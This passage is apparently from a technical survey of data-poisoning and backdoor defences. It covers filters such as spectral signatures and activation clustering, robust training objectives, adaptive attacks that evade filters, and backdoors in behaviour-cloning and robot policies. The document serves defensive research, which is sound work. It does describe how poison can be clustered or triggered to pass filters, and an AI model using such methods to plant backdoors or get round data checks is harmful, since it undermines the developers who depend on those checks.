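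A little trusted data can help resolve this conflict. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) studies a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to clients whose data the model handles badly. These clients send large updates even when they are honest, and an attacker's updates may also be large. Screening updates by size rejected 61–69% of malicious updates, but also 22–36% of updates from the honest clients with the highest losses. With 20 trusted examples per class, the paper's method rejected 86–100% of malicious updates and at most 10% of those from high-loss honest clients. An adaptive attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

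### How much rare examples matter

Rare examples make up a substantial part of many datasets. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that a learner has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible, even though some will turn out to be errors. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

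P(the model labels it correctly after training with it) − P(the model labels it correctly after training without it)

One study estimated how strongly models memorise each ImageNet example by training 2,000 models on random 70% samples of the data. About 32% of the examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The highly memorised examples included both unusual but useful pictures and mislabelled ones. For 1,298 test images, accuracy depended substantially on a single training image.

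A strict limit on influence rules out this kind of learning. Under differential privacy with a privacy parameter of 0.1, for example, no example's memorisation can exceed 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.10. Almost a third of ImageNet examples had memorisation at least three times that high. The average loss of accuracy might be modest, but it would fall mainly on unusual inputs. A filter that removes unusual examples has the same problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) assumes that no algorithm can reliably distinguish true examples from noise within rare groups.

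### Filters that measure harm

Some filters, including Nelson and colleagues' filter and Sever, already use the learner to decide what to remove, so the first premise doesn't apply to them. Sever also has a proven limit on the effect of whatever poison remains, as a robust objective should.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about filters that run once, independently of the learner. Developers can also combine the two approaches. A filter that excludes extreme inputs reduces the largest loss an attacker can cause, and a robust objective can then limit the influence of the poisoned data that remains.

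### Where the predictions differ

A fair comparison needs an attacker who adapts to each defence, and defences tuned to lose the same amount of accuracy on clean data. It should also vary the amount of poison, because an imperfect filter's value depends on how much poison it misses. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned examples. A filter that catches 90% stops an attacker who inserts 1,000, since only 100 remain, but not one who inserts 10,000.

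| Test | Prediction if a separate filter is enough | Prediction if the objective has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker redesigns the poison to pass the filter | Poison mild enough to pass does little harm | Poison that passes does almost as much harm as with no defence |
| The filter misses some of the poison | The remainder is too small to plant a backdoor | The remainder plants the backdoor unless training limits its influence |
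| The developer trains a different learner on the same filtered data | The protection carries over | The protection varies, because harm depends on the learner |
| The attacker's share of the data grows | The filter still removes recognisable poison, even beyond the share that a robust objective tolerates | The poison distorts the filter, while a robust objective keeps the damage within its limit up to a known share |
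| The data contains rare groups but no poison | The robust objective costs these groups more accuracy than the filter does | The filter costs them at least as much |

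## Experiments on classifiers: filters and altered training

Researchers have tested both kinds of defence most thoroughly on classifiers of images and short texts, mainly between 2008 and 2021. They inserted the poison themselves, so they knew which examples were poisoned and could count how many a filter removed. Most of the defences did very well in the papers that introduced them, but later attacks got past several. The original success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but how the defences failed is still relevant to whether a separate filter is enough.

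### Rejecting messages that do harm

The filter that Nelson and colleagues proposed for SpamBayes in 2008, reject on negative impact, measures how each new message affects a classifier:

1. Train one classifier on a sample of existing mail, and another on the same sample plus the new message.
2. Count the mistakes each classifier makes on a separate set of test messages.
3. Repeat this with other samples and average the difference.
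4. Reject the message if adding it causes substantially more mistakes.

Junk mail full of everyday words fails this test, because it raises the spam scores of words that appear in many legitimate messages. The contractor's spam about a competitor's bid may pass, because it changes the scores of only a few words, which may not appear in the test messages. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method stopped some indiscriminate attacks but failed against a later targeted one. An extended version also checks for errors on the attacker's target, but the defender must know the target.

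Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the method also doesn't carry over to neural networks. It requires about one training run per example, which might mean 50,000 runs for a modest image collection. The defender also has no test inputs that contain the trigger, so a backdoor causes no extra mistakes in the defender's tests. A filter that measures harm can therefore miss any harm that its test data doesn't cover.

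### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, adapted the spectral filter from robust statistics to neural networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, record the network's internal representation of every training image (a list of numbers from one of its later layers) and subtract the class average.
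3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class. The number removed is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The method uses representations because the trigger is hard to find in the pixels. A network that has learned the backdoor uses the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's chosen class, so its later layers amplify the trigger. When Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. They also tried robust optimisation methods from the family that includes Sever, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images either.

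The filter was tested on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added to one class of 5,000. Each added image had a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as its trigger. The added images amounted to only 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset, but the attack success rates were between 74% and nearly 100%. After filtering and retraining, the rates were almost the same as for a network trained on clean data. The highest was 8.3%, in a case where a clean network made the same mistake 8.0% of the time.

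In its worst case, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data, yet the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. This supports the view that an imperfect filter can remove enough poison to prevent a backdoor, at least when the attacker inserted barely enough to plant one.

Removing images and retraining had a negligible effect on accuracy. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from every class, because any class might be the target. That discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the original data. The retrained networks scored between 92.2% and 93.0% on clean test images, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

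Tran and colleagues proved that the filter works if the poisoned representations are far enough from the clean ones. If the poison makes up a share ε of a class, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

distance between the two averages ≥ σ · √(6/ε)

At ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at ε = 0.5%, about 35. The theorem doesn't establish that a network will separate the groups this far, and an attacker can try to keep them closer together.

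*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images that had neither a visible trigger nor a wrong label. It even specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught more than a dozen, so for those pairs the scores ranked the poisoned images as more ordinary than the clean ones. For the best pair, the filter caught almost half of the poisoned images.

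Researchers still use the method, and they have applied these filters to language data in several cases. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, uses the method on models of computer code.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues published a similar filter the same month. It also starts by training a network on the suspect data, then records the activations (the numerical outputs) of the last hidden layer for each example. The network may label both a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign "speed limit", but the activations should differ because it bases the first label on the stop sign and the trigger, and the second on the features of a speed-limit sign.

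For each class, the filter compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters. It always produces two clusters, even without poison, so the defender has to work out whether either is suspicious. The most reliable test was to train another network without one of the clusters, then use it to classify the examples left out. If it mostly gives them their original labels, they are probably clean. If it mostly assigns them to some other class, they are probably poisoned and probably came from that class. Another test, which takes less compute, compares the sizes of the clusters, because clean classes usually split more evenly.

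| Dataset | Poison in the affected class | Correctly sorted into poisoned and clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 10% | 99.97% |
| LISA traffic signs | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 10% | 100% |

Clustering the raw digit images instead of the activations sorted only 58.6% of them correctly. The filter also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which suggests it was not simply splitting classes along their natural divisions.

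Chen and colleagues repaired a poisoned digit classifier by correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing to train on them. This took 14 passes through those images, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. On a test set that mixed clean and triggered images, the error for each digit fell from over 31% to at most 1.6%.

They saw no obvious way around the filter, but they tested it only against attacks that were not designed to avoid it. The filter and spectral signatures both later did badly against triggers spread across the whole image. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clustering by internal features works poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so the outcome also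 depends on how a filter uses those features.

### Filters against an attacker who knows them

Koh and colleagues ran the most thorough early test of adaptive attacks on filters, using attacks meant to raise a classifier's overall error. They used linear classifiers and five filters. Two filters measured an example's distance from the class averages, one only along the line between the averages. The others measured distance from the nearest neighbours, loss under a model trained on all the data, and how far an example departed from the main patterns in the dataset. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, while the attacker added only 3% poison, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it.

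"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" tested older attacks and new ones against filters that remove suspicious training examples. The filters stopped all the older attacks it tested. The new attacks chose poisoned examples that would do the most damage while still looking acceptable, and an attack counted as successful only if it got past every filter. The new attacks raised error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

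Attacks lost little of their effect when they stayed within the filters' limits. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear models, attackers can place poisoned points close together to defeat filters that look for isolated points, without reducing the poison's effect. One of their attacks needed only 27 seconds of computation to reach 17% error on the spam data.

The results only partly support the case against filters. Two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, were less vulnerable, as the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues had implied. Sever did better than the one-off filters on the Enron data. In the Sever paper's tests, its worst error on that data at 3% poison was 13.53%, still more than four times the error without poison.

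### Minimising a trimmed loss

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, changed the learning objective itself. Trimmed loss lets the algorithm also choose which examples to count, so it minimises

Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the examples i in S

over both the parameters θ and the set S, which must contain a fixed share of the data, say 98%. Finding the exact minimum is generally too slow. The practical version trains a model, keeps the 98% of examples with the lowest loss, trains again on those, and repeats.

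The method relies on networks fitting clean examples before bad ones, which Shen and Sanghavi observed in several experiments. They therefore stopped the first few rounds of training early, before the network could memorise the poisoned examples. Without early stopping, the defence against backdoors performed poorly.

One experiment reproduced the backdoors of Tran and colleagues, with 5% of one CIFAR-10 class poisoned. In four settings, trimming reduced the attack success rate from 96–98% to between 0.1% and 1.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most half a percentage point and rose slightly in one setting.

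Trimming helped more with ordinary label errors. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 88.2%, close to the 90.7% from training on only the correctly labeled images. But the developer has to choose how much data to trim. On a small set of digits with 10% random errors, keeping a share of the data 5 percentage points below the true clean share gave 92.4% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Keeping a share 15 points below it gave 90.3%, because the algorithm discarded too many good examples.

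Shen and Sanghavi also proved that trimming recovers the true parameters of a linear model, up to an error that depends on the noise, if enough of the outputs are correct. Each round at least halves the remaining distance from the true parameters until that error dominates. The theorem assumes that the attacker has altered only the outputs, but a backdoor also alters the inputs.

### Anti-backdoor learning

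Three years later, Li, Koren and colleagues based a defence on the opposite observation in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and found that the network learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger that always comes with the same label is very easy to learn. On such data, a rule that keeps the examples with the lowest early loss would keep the poison and discard clean images.

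The amount of poison probably explains much of the disagreement. Shen and Sanghavi used about 250 poisoned images. Li and colleagues used 5,000 and found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster as their share grows. If so, a network should learn the poisoned and clean images at about the same speed at some amount in between, and the defender could do little to distinguish them by early loss. An attacker who knew which rule the defender used could aim for that amount.

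Anti-backdoor learning has two stages. During the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, the algorithm keeps each example's loss from settling below 0.5. Whenever an example falls below that level, training temporarily pushes its loss back up. Clean images stay near the limit, but many poisoned ones drop through it because the network learns them so quickly. The algorithm then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second stage it minimises

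L(θ) = (average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the 1% set aside)

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label. The poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so unlearning a small sample can weaken the backdoor for all of them, even if the defender doesn't find the rest.

Li and colleagues tested up to ten attacks on each of three image datasets, mostly with 10% of the training data poisoned. The accuracy columns below come from training on clean data, so they show how much accuracy a developer would lose by using the defence when there was no attack.

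| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, anti-backdoor learning | Average attack success, ordinary training | Average attack success, anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.12% | 88.41% | 97.73% | 7.69% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 97.87% | 96.41% | 99.38% | 7.27% |
| Subset of ImageNet | 89.93% | 88.31% | 99.63% | 6.00% |

Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. One CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time, and an attack that blends a faint second picture into the whole image succeeded 16–25% of the time. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success rates ranged from 5% to 27% across four attacks. With 70% poisoned, two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time.

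The comparison also favours the defence in one respect. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images) because augmentation weakens backdoors, but they used it with the defences. Augmentation may therefore account for some of the fall in attack success, and it usually improves accuracy too.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

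Hong and colleagues wanted a defence that would work without identifying the poison. They measured gradients during training and found that poisoned examples had larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Their defence used an existing algorithm from differential privacy. At each step, the algorithm shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no single example can move the parameters far, then adds random noise and updates the model.

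In a task of telling dresses from coats, with randomly flipped labels equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit. Clipping didn't help at all against the stronger attack of Steinhardt and colleagues. The relative loss was 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with the tighter of the reported clipping limits. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, but it is the kind of worst case that a robust objective is supposed to handle.

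The defence did better against targeted attacks. It stopped attacks that used a single poisoned example, and it forced attackers who used several to insert more. The researchers considered only noise levels that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%, which would still be a large loss for many products. They chose the settings for resistance to poisoning, and some gave no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the mathematical limits from differential privacy don't necessarily apply.

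Their measurements also suggest that clipping is weak against backdoors. When they added a white square to 1% of the training images and gave them all the same label, the poisoned gradients were unusually large at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the trigger. Clipping slows this learning but doesn't prevent it, because many small influences still add up.

### Practising on simulated poison

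*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* adapts adversarial training, in which a developer alters inputs to fool the model and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. According to the summary in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the developer instead creates poisoned examples during training and inserts them into the training batches. The resulting models resisted several attacks on image classifiers but lost some accuracy. The paper predicts that the strategy will extend to future attacks, but tests on existing attacks can't confirm this.

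*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports results for ordinary adversarial training, without simulated poison. With 5% of the data poisoned, a normally trained model misclassified only 1% of its training examples, so it had learned nearly all the poison. An adversarially trained model misclassified 7%, roughly what one would expect if it had not learned the poisoned 5% and had made a few mistakes on the rest.

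The experiment also measured error when an adversary could make small changes to the inputs. On the poisoned training data, this error was 100% for the normally trained model and 13% for the adversarially trained one. On test data, the adversarially trained model's error was 9%, the same as without poison. The paper suggests using this error on the training data as a warning, because it rose steadily with the amount of poison. Developers who use adversarial training could then use the error to decide when to inspect the data.

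Adversarial training protects only against changes like those the developer simulates. Tran and colleagues point out that a single pixel set to any colour falls outside the range of small changes that developers normally simulate. Widening the range to include it would mean training the model to ignore much larger differences between images.

### Both approaches on the same data

Li and colleagues compared anti-backdoor learning with the two neural-network filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, on CIFAR-10. They had each method pick the 1% of images most likely to be poisoned, then counted how many really were. The filters did well against two attacks but poorly against four whose triggers covered the whole image. Anti-backdoor learning, which uses the loss early in training, worked against all six and found the most poisoned images on average. At least for these attacks,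 a signal from the training process was more reliable than one from the finished network's representations.

They also compared ways of using the suspicious images after finding them. The attack used a simple patch and poisoned 10% of the data.

| Use of the suspicious images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 100% | 85.43% |
| Give them random labels | 30.23% | 83.76% |
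| Discard them and continue training the whole network | 99.12% | 83.64% |
| Discard them and train a new network from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% |
| Unlearn them (anti-backdoor learning) | 3.04% | 86.11% |

Discarding the suspicious images did little good unless the researchers also trained a new network, because the old one had already learned the backdoor. Even then, they had to discard 20% of the data. Discarding only 1% would have left at least nine-tenths of the poison, and in their other tests four of six attacks almost always succeeded with just 0.5% poison. Anti-backdoor learning got the same 3.04% in its main experiment, where it set aside only 1% of the data.

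This is the clearest evidence from these experiments for changing the objective. A filter that discards data has to catch nearly all the poison, whereas unlearning needs only a small sample of it. But the method still needs a filter to find that sample. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) also combines filtering and unlearning. It makes a backdoored network unlearn the examples that look clean and trains it further on the rest, which makes the network better at detecting poison. The defender then trains a clean model.

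The comparison is limited because the researchers who ran it had designed one of the competing methods, and because the attackers did not adapt to any of the defences. An attacker who knew about anti-backdoor learning might choose a trigger that networks learn slowly. Li and colleagues argue that such a trigger would be weaker or need more poison. Their data partly supports this. Attacks that networks learned more slowly tended to succeed less often, but the one learned most slowly still succeeded 88.5% of the time without a defence.

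### What small image datasets cannot show

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a filter for collections such as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, more than 100,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10. The filter combines an existing image model with a simple classifier trained to recognise poisoned images. Gupta and Passerone tested it on 176,200 images and three attacks. Developers can add a detector for each new attack, but only after someone has discovered the attack.

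The share of poison may be far smaller in a large dataset. Carlini and colleagues' private test used 1,000 poisoned images among about 400 million. Anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside 1% of the data, would then unlearn four million images, of which at least 99.97% were clean. If a defender applied spectral signatures to the whole dataset, the theorem's guarantee would hold only if the poisoned and clean averages were about 1,500 standard deviations apart. The filter might still work with a smaller gap.

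Web collections also lack the classes that these filters depend on. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine one label at a time, but a captioned photograph can have any description. Both methods also require the developer to train a model on the suspect data before training the final one. That takes little time with CIFAR-10, but it could nearly double the cost of training a very large model.

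Small datasets also make discarding data look less harmful than it may be. Every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 similar pictures, so a filter can remove hundreds of clean ones with no visible effect on average accuracy. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, and their filter still found the poison, but each animal made up half of the class, so the experiment didn't test how the filter treats small subgroups.

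## Experiments on learning from demonstrations and preferences

Developers often train models that steer cars or robot arms on demonstrations, which are records of situations and the actions an expert took in them. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which a model, called a policy once trained, learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A policy's actions partly determine what it will see next, so one mistake can cause others, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next photograph.

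Suppose a driving policy turns slightly too late and the car drifts onto the verge. The expert never drove there, so no demonstration shows how to get back to the road. The policy has to extrapolate, and a bad action takes the car even further from the situations the expert demonstrated.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that bounds how many mistakes an imitating policy makes. If the policy chooses wrongly in a fraction e of the situations an expert meets, its expected number of mistakes in a task of T steps is at most T²e. The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can spoil every remaining step. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per task if mistakes were isolated, but the average could reach about 5 if each first mistake ruined the rest of the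 task. Poisoned demonstrations raise the error rate, which does more harm the longer the task is.

Behaviour cloning minimises an ordinary average loss over N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a:

L(π) = (1/N) · Σ −log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. A recorded action adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives it a probability of one half, and 13.8 if the probability is one in a million. The loss has no upper limit, so a few absurd actions can have a large influence.

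For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, developers often minimise squared distance instead, which makes the policy predict the average of the recorded actions. If the expert applies a force of 0.5 in some situation and an attacker changes 20% of those records to −1, the policy learns to apply 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

### Training on the median batch

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, changed the learning objective with median of means, which takes the median of batch averages. Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, divides the pairs at random into M batches and computes the average loss ℓⱼ(π) in each batch j. In its simplest form, it then chooses the policy that minimises

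median of ℓ₁(π), ℓ₂(π), …, ℓ_M(π)

The attacker may replace any fraction ε of the pairs with anything. Liu and colleagues therefore limit each batch to 1/(3ε) pairs, which keeps at least two thirds of the batches clean. N pairs then make at least 3εN batches, and the εN bad pairs can spoil at most a third of them. For example, with 3,000 pairs and ε = 10%, a batch can hold three pairs, so there are 1,000 batches. The 300 bad pairs spoil the most batches when each falls in a different one, which still leaves 700 clean.

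If only a bare majority of batches were clean, the median would stay within the range of the clean values, but the attacker could push it to either end of that range. The larger margin prevents this. With 700 clean batches out of 1,000, the median lies between roughly the 200th and 500th smallest clean values, whatever the attacker does to the other 300.

The rule allows only two pairs per batch at 15% corruption and one at 20%. With one pair per batch, the method just takes the median of the individual losses. Once ε exceeds one third, even batches of one pair break the rule, although Liu and colleagues state their theorem for any ε below one half.

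### The theorem and the program

The theorem applies to a more elaborate objective, which compares each policy π with every possible rival π′:

minimise over π the largest value, over π′, of median ( ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) )

A policy scores badly if some rival policy has a much lower loss on the median batch. The expert's policy is one of the rivals, so a policy that scores well must predict the recorded actions almost as well as the expert's policy does.

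Liu and colleagues assume a finite list of candidate policies, Π, that includes the expert's. They prove that, with probability at least 1 minus a constant times δ, the learned policy's action probabilities are close to the expert's. The average squared distance between them, over the situations the expert meets, is at most a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ

where |Π| is the number of candidates and τ is the final value of the objective. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data. With a million candidates, 60,000 pairs and δ = 1%, it is about 0.0003. But τ includes a part of order ε, which is around 0.1 at 10% corruption, before constants, and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. It also includes any error from imperfect optimisation.

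A second theorem turns this distance into lost reward, and here compounding mistakes weaken the guarantee. Its limit is of order

(1/(1 − γ)²) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ )

where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. A value of 0.99 counts roughly the next 100 steps. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, but with τ around 0.1 the formula gives about 3,000. The theorem would then allow the policy to fail completely. Ignoring constants, it says something useful at this γ only if ε is below about 0.01%. Liu and colleagues note that no method can avoid the squared factor in the worst case unless it can interact further with the environment or knows how the environment responds to actions.

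The program used in the experiments also differs from the objective in the theorem, which is too hard to optimise exactly. At each step, the program reshuffles the data into batches, finds the batch with the median difference in loss, and uses it to adjust both the policy and a single rival. To save time, the experiments used several batches near the median. The policies were neural networks, and no proof shows that the program finds the best policy or the strongest rival. If it finds only a weak rival, the measured τ is too low, so the policy looks closer to the expert's than it is.

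The program nevertheless worked well in simulation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Liu and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs and varied the corruption from 0 to 20%. As corruption increased, ordinary cloning deteriorated drastically, while the robust version's reward barely changed and stayed close to what ordinary cloning earned on clean data. They found the same pattern on three other simulated robots. At 15% corruption, ordinary cloning didn't reach the expert's level even with 80,000 pairs. The robust version took 368 seconds to get within 5% of the expert on Hopper, compared with 88 seconds for ordinary cloning on clean data. On the other robots, it took 2.4 to 3.4 times as long as ordinary cloning on clean data.

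These tests resemble faulty recording more than a planned attack. The researchers chose pairs at random and replaced the actions with extreme or random values. No attacker adapted to the median rule. Compounding mistakes also seemed to matter little in these environments, because ordinary cloning matched the expert with very few clean demonstrations.

### Weighting whole demonstrations

Other methods try to identify bad demonstrations and give them less weight. Liu and colleagues compared theirs with Noisy BC, which repeatedly retrains a policy and weights each state-action pair by the probability the previous policy gave to the recorded action. They point out that this can reinforce mistakes, because if the first policy has learned from bad pairs, the next round gives those pairs more weight and gives less to unusual actions from honest demonstrators.

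Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, gave weights to whole demonstrations instead of single pairs. Their method measures how well the demonstrations agree, using entropy, which is high when a policy chooses its actions almost at random and low when it is predictable. It solves two problems together:

1. For any set of weights, find the policy with the highest entropy that still matches the weighted demonstrations on chosen features, such as how often the expert moves up from a given square.
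2. Choose the weights that make this entropy as low as possible.

A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the expert's behaviour look more random, so the second step reduces that demonstration's weight. Each weight must be between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to M, the smallest number of demonstrations the developer is willing to trust. The developer has to supply M, just as Liu and colleagues' batch rule requires an estimate of ε.

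On a small grid, the method gave zero weight to one adversarial demonstration mixed with two correct ones, and to three random demonstrations mixed with two correct ones. The resulting policies were right 83% and 92% of the time, respectively, compared with 100% with only the two correct demonstrations. Hussein and colleagues then tested the method on two standard control tasks, making false demonstrations by reversing the expert's actions. Performance held up until the false demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, when the policy became almost random.

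This method easily detects random demonstrations because they disagree with one another as well as with the expert. But an attacker could submit demonstrations that agree with one another. Suppose three honest people make tea, each adding the milk and sugar in a different order, and an attacker submits two identical demonstrations that leave out the tea bag. If the developer sets M to 2, the two false demonstrations may produce the lowest entropy, even though they are a minority of the data. Clustered poison exploits the same weakness in anomaly detectors.

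*Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning* (Hussein and Begum, 2023) turned the idea into a separate filter for videos. The filter flags videos in which the steps of a task follow a disruptive order, and it detected incorrect videos of tea-making and salad-making even when they made up 40% of the set. Several different learning algorithms produced better policies after the incorrect videos were removed. This is a practical advantage over Robust Behavior Cloning, which requires replacing the learner's objective. But the incorrect videos showed people doing a task wrongly, and no attacker had designed them to pass the filter.

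### Comparing demonstrations with a trusted sample

A developer who has some verified demonstrations doesn't need to assume that the majority is honest. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, used a verified set to weight the rest of the data. They trained a classifier to distinguish verified demonstrations from those in the main dataset, giving it equal numbers of each. If it assigns a demonstration a probability d of being from the verified set, the demonstration's weight is

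w = d / (1 − d)

With a perfect classifier, this ratio is a demonstration's frequency in clean data divided by its frequency in the main dataset. Suppose half of the main dataset is corrupted and looks nothing like the clean half. A clean demonstration is then twice as common in the verified set as in the main dataset, so d is 2/3 and the weight is 2. A corrupted demonstration gets a weight near zero. The weighted average loss therefore equals the average loss over clean data alone.

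Pandian and Baheri kept every weight between 0.001 and 2 for numerical stability. They describe their error bound as independent of the amount of corruption, provided the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the corrupted fraction of the data, and the lower limit is small enough. An upper limit of 2 meets the first condition only up to 50% corruption. At 80%, the upper limit would have to rise to 5. The term for the classifier's mistakes grows with (1 + upper limit)², so it would be four times as large, making the bound worse. The guarantee therefore depends on the amount of corruption through the upper limit the developer must choose.

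On four simulated robots, the method kept more than 80% of its clean performance with up to 60% of the demonstrations corrupted. Ordinary behavior cloning kept only about half of its clean performance at 60% corruption. The verified set was 20% of the expert demonstrations, which could take a lot of checking on a large project. With little corruption, the method sometimes did 3% to 7% worse than the best alternative.

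Some of the results are hard to interpret. The method still did well in many tests where every demonstration in the main dataset was corrupted, even though the weights had no clean demonstrations to favour, and the theory can't explain why. One of the four kinds of corruption reversed the rewards, which behaviour cloning doesn't use. The others added random noise to situations or actions, or shuffled the order of events. None came from an attacker trying to make false demonstrations look verified.

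### Backdoors in cloned policies

The tests so far measured general performance, which a backdoor need not affect. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in a simulated car race where the policy sees the track from above and picks one of five actions. They added a small red patch to some of the images in which the expert had accelerated. They changed none of the actions, so all the demonstrations remained correct, as in other clean-label attacks.

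When 5% of the accelerating images, or 2.31% of the dataset, were poisoned, the policy accelerated 96% of the time with the patch in view, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, it drove about as well as the clean-data policy, with an average score of 839 compared with 841.

Kalra and colleagues also measured how much harm a limited number of triggers could do while the policy was driving. Showing the patch at 100 random moments reduced the average score only from 833 to 795, because the triggered action, accelerating, is often harmless. Showing it when the policy was most certain of a different action reduced the average to about −4,700, though results varied widely between runs. A wrong action at such a moment puts the car in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The attack success rate at single moments is therefore a poor measure of the harm a backdoor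 can do over a whole drive.

They tested no defence, but the attack's design suggests how the methods above would perform. At 2.31% corruption, Liu and colleagues' rule allows batches of up to 14 pairs, and about 28% of such batches would contain a poisoned pair. Since the recorded actions are correct, these batches needn't have unusually high losses, so the program could often pick one of them as the median batch. This would not violate the rule's theorem, which covers only the situations the expert met, none of which contain the patch.

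Weighting whole demonstrations might not help either. If the attacker spread the poison evenly, each demonstration of 1,000 images would contain about 23 poisoned ones, leaving no clean demonstrations to weight more heavily.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested a backdoor on a real robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained the model on 320 clean recordings of the arm moving a toy brick, plus a few poisoned recordings whose instructions contained a trigger word.

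| Poisoned recordings | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

The first row shows that the unfamiliar word alone lowered the performance of a model trained only on clean data from 50% to 27.8%, so the further drop caused by the single poisoned recording starts from 27.8%. With three poisoned recordings, just under 1% of the data, the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there. Each model had 90 trials with the trigger word, but the experiment covered only one task, one model and one word.

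Bühler and Schutera left defences to future work, but suggested auditing datasets and looking for anomalous movements. A filter would probably have caught their poison, because the camera image and target position never changed within each poisoned recording, but a more careful attacker could record a plausible movement. Bühler and Schutera also recommended tracking the provenance of recordings, since hobbyists and laboratories share them freely. One community collection contained about 22,900 recordings from 481 datasets, so poisoning 1% of it would take roughly 230 recordings. Nobody knows whether an attacker would need that many or whether a handful would still be enough.

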